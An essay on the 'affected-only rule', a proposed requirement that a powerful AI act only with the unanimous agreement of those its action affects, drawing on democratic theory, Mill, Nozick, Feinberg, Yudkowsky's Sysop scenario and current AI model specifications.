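# Requiring agreement only from the people an AI's action affects

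## Why ask only the people affected

The affected-only rule is a proposed limit on what a powerful AI may do. It allows an AI to take an action if everyone the action affects agrees to it, whatever other people think. The rule responds to an old difficulty in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. People want different things, and they disagree about religion, the treatment of animals, how to bring up children and how much danger to accept for the sake of progress. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, could end such disagreements by remaking the world to suit one side.

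A cautious designer might allow the AI to act only where all of humanity agrees. Such an AI could not impose one group's values on another through its actions, but it would do almost nothing.

### How quickly unanimity fails

Suppose that each person objects to a proposal with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody among n people objects is then

(1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. It falls below 50% at 69 people. For eight billion people, it is a decimal point followed by about 35 million zeros. More agreeable people would hardly help, because a worldwide proposal would have even odds only if each person's chance of objecting were about one in 11.5 billion.

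Real objections are correlated, because people get their views from the same churches, newspapers and parties, and some proposals anger many people while others anger hardly anyone. For a given average rate of objection, this makes unanimity more likely than the formula suggests. Suppose that one person in a million objects to each of nine proposals in ten, and one person in ten objects to the tenth. The average rate is still about 1%, but a group of 1,000 would agree unanimously about 90% of the time. Among eight billion people, though, even the less contentious proposals would each have about 8,000 objectors. So correlation can make unanimity workable for a town, but not for humanity as a whole unless there are proposals to which nobody objects.

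Paying objectors may not be enough to win everyone's agreement when many people are asked. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree, where each person alone knows what a yes would be worth to them. They proved that if those private values are independent, the probability of reaching an efficient yes (one whose total gains exceed its total losses) goes to zero as the number of people grows. People who mind only a little can claim to mind a lot, and as the group grows, the payments needed to keep them honest eventually cost more than the project can fund.

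Correlation changes the answer here too. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) models a polluting plant whose neighbours each hold a veto and have correlated costs, for instance because the same scientific findings shape everyone's opinion of the pollution. In the simplest version of the scheme, a neighbour who reports a high cost gets money only if every other neighbour does too. Someone with a low cost thinks that outcome unlikely, so they rarely gain by lying, and in large groups the plant can run whenever running it is efficient. This result requires a mediator who can borrow to cover any shortfall. The veto is also fairly weak, because each neighbour must accept or refuse the scheme based on the payment they expect, before anyone knows how it will turn out. A neighbour who minds the pollution very much may end up with the plant and no money. The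 model also covers only people who would accept some amount of money in exchange for their agreement, and someone who regards an action as sacrilege may not.

### The rule as a procedure

The affected-only rule keeps the demand for unanimity and reduces n. It has four steps.

1. Someone proposes an action. This could be a user, a community or the AI itself.
2. The AI, or a body that supervises it, works out the affected set: all the people on whom the action would have an effect of the kind that counts. Each of them is an affected party.
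3. The AI or the supervising body puts the proposal to every affected party.
4. If they all agree, the AI may act, whatever anyone outside the set thinks. If one of them refuses, the AI may not act, though the proposer can change the plan and start again.

Suppose a farmer asks an AI to dam a stream from which 25 people draw water. If each of them has a 1% chance of objecting, the dam goes ahead about 78% of the time. Someone on another continent who believes nobody should ever dam a stream has no say in the decision.

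The improvement is smaller than it looks, because p changes as n shrinks. People who depend on a stream have more reason to object to a dam than people picked at random. If each of them has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that they all agree falls to about 7%. The rule works best for actions that affect few people, most of whom welcome them.

The second step also involves a value judgment. The dam may truly distress the person on the other continent. If that distress counts as an effect, the affected group can grow back towards the whole of humanity, and the rule becomes unworkable again. Someone would have to decide not to count it, and the distant objector could reasonably call that decision an imposition.

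Some choices are self-regarding, meaning that their relevant effects fall only on the person or community making them, and the rule leaves these entirely to that person or community. John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty starts from much the same category, though the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving individuals the final say on personal matters can conflict with a preference that everybody shares. The category is harder to apply to a community, because its members may disagree. A village's new curfew may affect only that village, but the villagers who hate it are affected too, and each could block it unless they had earlier accepted some other way for the village to decide.

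A spillover is an effect on someone outside the group that made or agreed to a decision. If the dam lowers the water table under a farm in the next valley, its owners belong in the affected set, so agreement among the original 25 is not enough.

### Veto, vote, hearing and compensation

*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea of tying decisions to the people they affect at least as far back as the Justinian Code, the sixth-century collection of Roman law. A rule of private law in the Code holds that what touches all must be approved by all (*quod omnes tangit debet ab omnibus approbari*). Read literally, the rule gives each affected person the power to refuse. Modern democratic theory still defends giving affected people a say, but it has mostly dropped that power. The say can take several forms, all weaker than what the affected-only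 rule grants.

A veto is the power to stop an action by refusing agreement. A vote adds one person's preference to a count that may go against them. A hearing obliges the decision-maker to listen first, but the decision-maker still decides. Compensation gives a person something in return for a loss, but not necessarily the right to prevent it. The differences are large in practice. If 25 people each have a 10% chance of opposing the dam, a majority vote almost always lets it through, while giving each of them a veto stops it about 93% of the time.

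Political theorists use the term "all-affected principle" for the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The usual defence of this principle falls well short of giving each person a veto, and Warren's account is a good example. On this account, people's claim to inclusion grows with how deeply a decision affects their ability to govern and develop their own lives, and inclusion can mean voting, speaking, organising, protesting, suing, or having a group speak for them. The working examples are parent-teacher associations, user groups through which a Canadian health authority consults patients with complex diabetes, and transport authorities that ask riders and property owners about a new subway line. None of these lets a single parent or property owner block a decision. Arguments for the all-affected principle therefore do not by themselves justify the affected-only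 rule.

The case for requiring affected people's agreement, rather than only giving them a say, is that a say may do little for a minority. If the fear is that an AI will impose some people's values on others, a majority vote among those affected still lets the majority impose its values on the rest. But a veto lets each affected party preserve the status quo, which suits some people far better than others. Anyone who sees that their agreement is valuable can also hold out for a larger share of the gains.

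Writers on AI sometimes propose a veto for a particular group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) imagines asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so a developer who simply added up the answers would build the model. The paper suggests that copyright holders might instead have the power to refuse, however large the majority. One justification it offers is that respect for persons requires taking their claims of ownership seriously. Another is that everyone would favour such a veto once they understood its costs and benefits. The argument depends on a claim that copyright holders already have, so it would not by itself give a veto to anyone else the model affects, such as a writer who loses readers to it.

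### The Sysop scenario

A similar rule appeared early in writing about AI, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI that improves itself. In one future Yudkowsky describes, a superintelligence becomes the "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. The Sysop does whatever the inhabitants ask, within certain rules of citizenship. It refuses to kill one person at another's request, to give anyone more than their share of resources, or to transfer people's minds into computers against their will. The glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

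Yudkowsky arrived at this picture by criticizing a looser one, in which each community lives under an AI of its own choosing. He argued that if new AIs keep appearing, one will eventually be an aggressor and overpower everyone who lacks perfect defences. But perfect defences would also let a community's rulers create and torture victims whom no outsider could reach. Under a Sysop, many communities could still exist, but the Sysop would step in against both kinds of abuse. Later proposals for an archipelago, a society of many self-governing communities that people may leave, face the same two dangers.

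The Sysop differs from the affected-only rule in how it decides whose agreement an action needs. It gives each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system, then relies mostly on the boundaries between shares rather than asking people. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, a person can do anything with their own matter, but a request to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house fails. Finding the affected parties becomes easy because the Sysop's rules settle the hard question of which effects count in advance, and a neighbour's disgust at what someone does within their own share does not count.

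Consent also comes late in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI builds advanced nanotechnology, becomes the Sysop, and spreads its machines across the Earth before offering people a choice between moving into computers and staying behind. The step that affects everyone most, the founding of the Sysop, happens before anyone can refuse. Yudkowsky thought this decision belonged to a well-made AI rather than its programmers, and that the AI would choose a Sysop only if the facts favoured one. That answer leaves out politics. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) made much the same complaint about the wider plans of the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's text, and called the neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

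### The operator and everyone else

Even an AI far short of superintelligence can affect people other than those it works for. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that are often confused. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and the system also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants but is not socially aligned.

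They say the difference lies in externalities, which they define as effects an AI has on others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. This is close to the idea of a spillover, but payment alone is enough to prevent an externality. A factory that pays its neighbours for the noise without asking them imposes no externality in this sense, though it would still need their agreement under the affected-only rule.

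Korinek and Balwit also do not want every externality removed. In their view, an AI that creates a great deal of value but displaces some workers may be worth having if society would choose that balance. Under the affected-only rule, one displaced worker could stop it if losing a job counts as an effect. Where a society cannot rank all its options, Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems follow the comparisons on which people do agree, and they would relax the standard from universal to near-universal agreement to cover more cases. They observe that agreement generally shrinks as a group grows. The affected-only rule makes the group smaller instead of relaxing the unanimity standard.

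In current alignment research, the approach closest to this rule is contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them. Tan and colleagues propose that developers align each kind of AI with norms negotiated by the people with a stake in it, so that different systems can serve different ends within shared limits. Those people would agree to standards for a type of system rather than consent to each of its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for governing companies' AI agents, relies on actual contracts. A contract needs the agreement of its parties, but it often affects other people too.

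Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe an ideal much closer to the affected-only rule, in which everyone whom a decision might affect meets to negotiate an agreement. One way they suggest of scoring an arrangement is to multiply together the gains of the N people affected, each measured against what that person would have without cooperation:

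Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

If any one person gains nothing, the product is zero however much the others gain, so the formula gives each person something close to a veto. It also assumes that someone has already worked out who the N people are. Levine and colleagues accept that bringing these people together to negotiate is generally infeasible. They would have an AI choose among less demanding substitutes, from simulating the negotiation to following a fixed rule, according to how much accuracy the case requires. Most of these substitutes don't involve asking the affected people anything, so a person's "agreement" is a prediction that they have had no chance to correct.

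When people cannot agree, Tan and colleagues rely partly on hypothetical agreement of this kind and partly on reasoning close to that behind the affected-only rule. They argue that in many cases an AI imposes minimal externalities on others. People who disagree in such a case lose only the benefit of cooperating, and it is "no great loss" if each party runs its own AI for its own goals. Disagreement becomes dangerous where the externalities are substantial and negative, because the parties may damage one another, or some may gain by making others worse off. Tan and colleagues have no procedure that guarantees a settlement in those cases, but they hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. The affected-only rule is stricter in those cases, because the AI does not act until every affected party agrees.

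## Which effects give someone a claim to be asked

Nearly everything an AI might do affects somebody, so the affected-only rule needs a test of which effects give a person a claim to be asked. Philosophers and political theorists have developed at least five such tests, mostly while arguing about who should vote or what the law may forbid. An effect might count because it makes any difference to a person's life, because it sets back their interests, because it breaches their rights, because it subjects them to rules or force, or simply because they say they mind.

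An invented case shows how much the choice of effects changes who must be asked. A village of 200 people asks an AI to build a large, highly productive greenhouse on land the village owns. The greenhouse would draw water from a river, leaving less for 150 people downstream. Its cheap tomatoes would undercut 3,000 farmers in another region. It would spoil the view for one person who lives just outside the village. It would also offend a religious group whose 40,000 members live elsewhere and believe that food should grow only under the open sky. Everyone in the village wants the greenhouse, so only outsiders' objections could stop it.

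### Any difference at all

The broadest test counts everyone whose life the action would change in any way. It is appealing because nobody has to judge which effects matter. A designer who excludes distress or lost income, for example, has already sided with the people who think those effects are unimportant.

Hardly anyone defends the test in this bare form. The political theorist Robert Goodin came closest, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He limited the test to effects on interests, but removed nearly every other limit. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know its outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part in making the decision. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. He concluded that, in principle, virtually everyone in the world should have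 a vote on virtually everything.

Although a worldwide vote would at least produce a decision, a worldwide veto brings back the unanimity problem in a worse form. Small changes in timing can alter which child a couple conceives, so if the greenhouse's lorries delay enough commuters, the greenhouse will eventually affect people who don't yet exist and can't agree to anything.

The test also implies that no action concerns only the person who takes it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and must leave people free in whatever concerns only themselves. Mill himself raised the objection that everything a person does affects others. People who ruin their health or squander their money also hurt those who love or depend on them, and they set a bad example. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen made the same objection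 in 1873, writing that separating acts that concern oneself from acts that concern others is like separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space.

Mill had already conceded that self-regarding conduct, which affects the person themselves "directly, and in the first instance", can then affect others through them. Such conduct loses its protection when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody. If a man drinks so much that he can't feed his children, society may punish him for neglecting the children but not for drinking. Similarly, it may punish a police officer for being drunk on duty but not for being drunk at home. Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom when someone breaks no duty and hurts no particular person.

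This is a reasonable answer, but it means that identifying self-regarding matters requires a view about what people owe one another, as well as tracing causes.

### A setback to interests

In 1960 the political theorist J. C. Rees pointed out that Mill often wrote of conduct that affects other people's *interests*, a narrower category than conduct that affects them at all. An interest here is a stake in something that makes a person's life go well, such as health, income or a safe home. A mother may grieve when her adult son leaves the family's religion, but her interests are as secure as before.

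Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, suggests that people are "relevantly affected" by a decision when their interests are at stake. Icelanders have no claim to influence what a school board in Waco, Texas, puts in its curriculum, because it affects none of their interests. But if the teachers in Waco use a hair spray that destroys the ozone layer, Icelanders do have a claim to some influence. The test also explains what is wrong with using national borders to settle who gets a say. Arrhenius imagines the United States choosing between a nuclear test in Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. A referendum limited to American citizens would favour the site near the border.

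The interests test fits the purpose of a veto, since it protects people with something to lose. But people can have a great deal to lose from a decision that is plainly someone else's. Robert Nozick gave the best-known examples in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one, four men propose to a woman, and her answer will deeply affect all of them. Nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. In another, an orchestra earns a good living only because Arturo Toscanini conducts it, and if he retires, most of the musicians will end up in worse jobs. Nozick thought this gave them no right to a say in whether he retires. The affected-only rule would give each affected person a veto, which is stronger than a vote, so any rejected suitor could forbid the wedding and any musician could stop Toscanini from retiring.

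*Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the limits of the all-affected principle, adds the case of a university hiring a lecturer. The candidates care about the result more than anyone, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring panel. The chapter separates who should decide from how they should decide. A woman choosing a husband ought to be considerate of the men she turns down, even though the choice is hers alone. Being affected often gives people a claim to such consideration, which is much less than a veto. Sometimes it doesn't give them even that. A hiring panel should treat candidates fairly, but it shouldn't pick the one who most needs the job.

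Defenders of the all-affected principle usually reply that it applies only within the limits set by rights, such as a person's right to choose a spouse and a university's right to choose its staff. This reply handles the examples, but it relies on rights rather than the principle to decide the hard cases.

Theorists also disagree about whether gains should count as well as losses. Andreas Bengtson argues in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* that they should. He finds two main reasons behind the all-affected principle: people need an opportunity to protect their interests, and they should govern themselves. Both reasons apply to people who stand to gain as well as those who stand to lose. Suppose a health service will build a clinic in one of two towns. Neither town will be worse off than it is now, but each has an interest in where the clinic goes and a reason to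 protect that interest.

This argument is persuasive for voting but much weaker for vetoes. The greenhouse would benefit everyone who buys its tomatoes, but a veto over the greenhouse wouldn't help them get the tomatoes. Only a power to make the AI go ahead when others refuse would do that, and the affected-only rule gives nobody that power. Adding the beneficiaries to the affected set would mostly create more people who could hold out for payment. However, people do have good reason to want a veto over benefits they don't want, such as unwanted medical treatment that would improve their health.

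### Losses through prices

The distant tomato farmers would lose income, and income is one of their interests. But economists call such losses pecuniary externalities, meaning effects that reach people only through market prices, and usually exclude them when deciding which effects call for a remedy.

The main reason is that when a price falls, buyers save what sellers lose on the same sales. Suppose the farmers sell 10,000 tonnes of tomatoes a year, and competition from the greenhouse lowers the price by €100 a tonne. If they go on selling the same amount, they lose €1 million a year and their buyers save €1 million. The greenhouse's own tomatoes are a further gain if buyers value them at more than they cost to grow. By contrast, if the village doesn't have to pay for the river water, it may take it even when the people downstream lose more than the village gains.

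Letting people veto an action because it loses them sales would also be impractical, since any established business could then forbid a cheaper or better competitor. Mill thought that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination profits from other people's disappointment. He wrote that society doesn't recognise any right of the losers to be spared this, unless the winner used force or fraud.

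Offsetting one person's loss with another's gain makes sense under a rule that adds up gains and losses, but the affected-only rule does not add them up. A farmer who has to sell the farm is no better off because strangers are saving the same amount on their shopping. The remaining argument is Mill's, that nobody has a right to keep their customers. That may be correct, but it again uses rights, rather than effects, to decide who has a claim to be asked.

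When markets work well, a price change only moves money between people. But Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people lack information or can't insure themselves against bad luck, price changes can also make an economy less efficient. They can also harm people as seriously as a physical injury. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply in Bengal in 1943 was not exceptionally low, and that rural labourers starved largely because wartime spending had raised the price of rice beyond what they could afford. Historians still dispute how much a poor harvest contributed. If Sen is right, a rule that ignored price effects would have given most of the people who died no claim to be asked.

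Because wages are prices, a rule that excludes losses suffered through the market also excludes losing a job to a cheaper AI. If an AI does a job for less than a person can live on, the worker it replaces has no claim to be asked. This exclusion keeps the number of people who must be asked manageable, but it leaves out what may be the main way AI harms people who never use it.

### A breach of rights

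Nozick thought that people have a claim to be asked when an action would violate their rights, chiefly rights over their bodies and over property they acquired fairly. He doubted that any decisions remain in which people can claim a say merely because they are affected, once we exclude those actions and the decisions that others have a right to make.

The rights test handles his examples easily, because the suitors have no right to the woman's hand and the musicians have no right to Toscanini's labour. The test also tends to produce small sets of affected people that can be worked out in advance, as the rules of Yudkowsky's Sysop did.

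One weakness of a strict rights test is that tiny breaches count. If smoke from a chimney drifts over a thousand gardens, each gardener gets a veto. Nozick accepted that forbidding all pollution would exclude too much. He suggested that a society should permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, with compensation for those who bear the costs. That is sensible, but it replaces consent with a calculation of costs and benefits. All of these tests need a rule for how large an effect must be before it counts.

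The opposite weakness is that serious losses may not count. A family that has fished a river for generations without legal title to it could lose its living without anyone having to ask its permission. *Who Should Decide?* gives an example from its author's life. The author, an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. The author thought the American election had higher stakes, since a person can leave Britain but can't escape an American president's climate policy, but being left out of the referendum felt like the greater wrong. This was partly because Britain could easily have given long-term European residents a vote, whereas the United States could not have given one to the world. It was also because Europeans had moved to Britain on the understanding that they would keep certain rights, and Britain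 then changed the terms on its own.

The chapter admits that this is debatable, because member states had always been free to leave the European Union. But it suggests that people can have a claim to be asked when they have built their lives on an arrangement that someone else wants to change. An established fishing family would have the same sort of claim. The parties are likely to dispute whether such expectations amount to rights.

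### Being bound or forced

The all-subjected principle, the main rival of the all-affected principle in democratic theory, gives a say to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Its supporters argue that giving people orders, or threatening them with force, overrides their will in a way that a side effect doesn't, so whoever does it owes them a justification. In 2008 the political theorist Arash Abizadeh applied the principle to immigration, arguing that a state's citizens are not entitled to settle its border controls alone because those controls threaten foreigners with force.

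"Subjected" can mean either that someone threatens a person with sanctions or that someone claims the authority to command them, and *Who Should Decide?* gives a counterexample to each. If a stranger insists on entering my flat, I may have the police keep them out without consulting them first. A teacher claims authority over her pupils when she sets an exam or tells them to stay in their seats, but her authority doesn't depend on their having a say in these decisions. Giving each of these people a veto would have even stranger results, because I would need a burglar's agreement to put a lock on my door.

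The chapter also casts doubt on whether taking part in a decision preserves anyone's autonomy, since a minority that loses a vote still has to obey. This objection is weaker against the affected-only rule, because nobody who holds a veto can be outvoted.

The greater problem with using the subjection test for an AI is that it leaves out people who are affected without being given orders. Arrhenius considers a version that gives a say to the people a law legally binds, and uses the example of Sweden's nuclear plants on the coast opposite Copenhagen. Swedish safety laws don't bind the Danes, who would nonetheless suffer much of the harm from an accident. Similarly, an AI could change the course of a river or put a whole industry out of business without giving anyone an order. Subjection is therefore a poor test for an AI that builds things, though it is a good one for an AI that polices people.

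### Saying that one minds

Under the self-report test, the affected person judges whether an effect counts, whereas under all the earlier tests someone else can. The case for this test is that people usually know better than anyone else what matters to them. The economist John Harsanyi made this a principle in 1977, holding that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate measure of what is good or bad for them.

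Harsanyi then excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and a veto would need at least those exclusions. The test also misses some people who are affected. Someone downstream who hasn't heard about the greenhouse has nothing to report, and someone who has always been poor may not think a further loss worth mentioning. And since it is easy to say you mind, anyone who hopes for a payment has a reason to say so.

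Objections based on sincere disgust or disapproval are harder to deal with. Mill denied that they have the same weight as the wishes of the person whose life it is. He compared taking offence at someone's opinion to a thief's desire to take a purse, and that person's feeling for their own opinion to the owner's desire to keep it.

Joel Feinberg was more willing to count offence as a reason for legal limits, though he distinguished it from harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined harm, for the purposes of criminal law, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Losing customers to a better shop doesn't count, because the loss isn't a wrong, and neither does a trespass that wrongs the owner without setting back their interests. *Offense to Others* (1985) illustrates offence with an imagined bus ride on which other passengers do one revolting but harmless thing after another.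 Feinberg thought the law could sometimes forbid such conduct. That decision should depend on weighing how intense and lasting the offence is, how many people would share it and how easily they could avoid it against the value of the conduct and whether it could happen somewhere else.

Feinberg thinks people have a much weaker case when they are upset only by knowing that something is happening out of their sight. They are upset because they believe the conduct is wrong, so banning it for their sake would amount to enforcing that belief. The religious group is in this position, since its members will never see the greenhouse. The neighbour has to look at it every day and so has at least the start of a claim, although the sight of a greenhouse is not revolting.

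Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion by arguing from equality. *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, about what people will enjoy or have themselves, from external preferences, about what others should enjoy or have. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, some people who never swim may want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their wishes, each swimmer's interest counts twice, once through the swimmer and once through an admirer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the town still counts each person's preference only once.

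Hart may well be right about votes, but vetoes aren't added up, and a veto based on an external preference gives one person control over another's life. Sen's 1970 theorem about the conflict between personal liberty and unanimous preference depends on preferences of this kind. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

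If each man decides what he reads, only the libertine will read the book, but both would prefer that only the prude read it. The conflict disappears if each man's preferences concern only what he reads himself.

So there are strong reasons to ignore external preferences, but we can't always pick them out. Someone who wants to live among people of their own faith wants something for their own life, and also wants other people to live in a particular way. Dworkin recognised this problem in the case of a white student who prefers white classmates, and treated that preference as parasitic on an external one. A religious community that wants to remain religious could reasonably object to having its preference treated the same way.

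### Who must agree to the greenhouse

The table shows whose agreement the AI would need under each test.

| Test | People downstream | Distant farmers | Neighbour | Religious group | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tomato buyers, and in time nearly everyone |
| Setback to interests | Yes | Only if price losses count | Yes, if a pleasant view is an interest | No, on most accounts | Tomato buyers, if gains count |
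| Breach of rights | Only if they have a right to the water | No | Only if she has a right to the view | No | Nobody |
| Rules or coercion | No | No | No | No | Would-be trespassers, on the coercion reading |
| Own report | If they mind | If they mind | If she minds | If they mind | Anyone who minds |

The choice of test largely decides whether the AI can build the greenhouse. Under the interests test, 151 outsiders are affected if price losses and gains don't count. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that they all agree is about 22%. Counting the farmers' losses raises the number of outsiders to 3,151 and lowers that chance to practically zero. Under the self-report test, the AI can't build the greenhouse if everyone in the religious group minds. Under the subjection test, even if the river runs dry, only a would-be trespasser has to agree.

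None of these results is satisfactory. The interests test comes closest to identifying the people who need protection, but it needs some account of rights to handle the suitors and ordinary competition. Feinberg defines harm as a setback to interests that is also a wrong. This definition combines interests and rights, and is probably the best starting point for a workable rule. It would give the people downstream a veto if they have a claim to the water, but would not give one to the religious group.

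American law alone has two different rules for who is entitled to a river's water. In most eastern states, everyone who owns land along a river may make reasonable use of its water. In much of the West, whoever first put the water to use has priority when it runs short. Under the western rule, people downstream who have irrigated their fields for a century could insist on their full supply against a new greenhouse. In the East, they might have to accept less if the village's use were reasonable.

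The affected-only rule can't be used to choose between these systems. It identifies whose agreement an action needs only once someone has supplied a list of rights, and the dispute over the river is about what belongs on that list. Asking everyone with a stake in the list to agree on it wouldn't help, because someone would first have to decide which stakes count. The list has to come from existing law, an earlier settlement or the people who design the AI. Whoever supplies it makes a contested value judgment of the kind the rule is supposed to keep an AI from imposing.

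*Who Should Decide?* concludes that no general test exists and that each answer depends on the purposes of a particular practice. People may choose which charity gets their money because the money is theirs and charity is meant to be voluntary. Teachers set exams because this tends to produce good exams. Arrhenius is more hopeful about general principles, and argues that one can be correct as an ideal even if nobody could follow it as an everyday procedure. Either position leaves an AI's designers with much to work out, because an ideal that is too demanding to follow needs practical substitutes, and a superintelligence would probably do things for which no established practice exists.

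### The rules for Claude and ChatGPT

The two best-known documents on how AI models should behave both distinguish risks that users take for themselves from harm to other people, but neither gives those other people a veto.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on them. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider physical, psychological, financial and societal harms to users, third parties, non-human beings and society. This list covers more kinds of effect than most of the five tests, and it does not exclude losses caused by price changes.

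But each effect carries much less weight than it would under the affected-only rule. Claude is supposed to weigh possible harms against benefits, considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would reach and how directly Claude would cause it. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. It also regards causing harm directly as generally worse than helping someone else cause it, as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught the burglar to pick locks. If the village asked Claude to design the greenhouse, Claude would have to weigh the damage to the people downstream, but it wouldn't need their agreement.

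Consent matters mainly where the risk is the user's own. Someone who wants information that could harm only themselves has a stronger case for getting it. If a person decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect their decision. Mill's view is similar but more absolute. Anthropic also wants Claude to be careful about helping with minor crimes that harm only the person committing them, such as mild drug use, and to be more cautious where vulnerable people may be using Claude.

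OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which covers the models behind ChatGPT. The October 2025 *Model Spec* aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

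Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new text on what a model should do when it expects a user to regret something, such as sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think again, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under the affected-only rule, the same principle would forbid an AI from predicting that the people its action affects would agree and then proceeding as if they had. But OpenAI applies the principle to the people who give the model instructions, not to bystanders.

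Under the new Model Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless they have explicit instructions to the contrary. But Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets the change, though he reports that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, it makes no practical difference because users could already do this. Root-level rules, including those against breaking the law, still apply. If a side effect violates none of them, the user can waive the precaution, even though someone else may bear the effect.

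## How large an effect must be, and who decides

Even after an AI's designers have settled which kinds of effect give someone a claim to be asked, the group of affected people will tend to grow. Smoke, noise and risk weaken with distance but rarely stop at a definite line, so an action that harms a few people badly usually harms many more slightly. Without a minimum size of effect, nearly every action affects nearly everyone. A single lorry journey adds a trace of carbon dioxide to the air everyone shares, and if that trace gives each person a veto, nobody can drive the lorry.

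### Thresholds and small losses

The obvious remedy is a threshold, but a threshold would let an AI cause large total losses without anyone's agreement. Suppose an effect counts only if it costs a person at least one dollar. An AI could then take an action that costs each of 8 billion people one cent, for a total of $80 million, without asking anyone. A thousand such actions would cost each person $10 and the world $80 billion. If the AI took a thousand of them every day, each person would lose $3,650 a year, which is more than hundreds of millions of people have to live on. Lowering the threshold to half a cent would make these actions require agreement, but it would also let any one of 8 billion people stop an action that brought billions of dollars in benefits.

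The same is true of risks. If an AI is allowed to ignore any risk of death below one in a million, it is allowed to expose everyone alive to a risk just under that level, which would kill nearly 8,000 people on average.

A fixed sum of money also matters more to some people than to others, since a dollar is a day's food for some. Lagerspetz (2015) adds in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that significance depends partly on what other people have at stake. A loss of money that would seem serious in most settings seems minor beside a threat to someone's life. A threshold set as a share of each person's income would treat rich and poor more evenly, but small losses could still fall below it.

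Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known moral version of this problem. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in agony by the end. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

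If the threshold were the smallest effect a person can notice, none of these torturers would need anyone's agreement. Parfit thought they were obviously acting wrongly, and considered two explanations. Perhaps pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, in which case each torturer slightly harms a thousand people. Or perhaps an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. A designer who accepted only the first explanation would have to drop the threshold, and would face the problem of the lorry again. The second explanation is more promising, because it suggests keeping the threshold but applying it to the combined effect of many actions.

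### Judging many actions together

An AI's supervisors could apply the threshold to a policy, or to everything the AI does in a year. The thousand one-cent actions, which need nobody's agreement when judged separately, would then count as one policy that costs each person $10. This identifies the right victims, but there are 8 billion of them and each could veto the policy.

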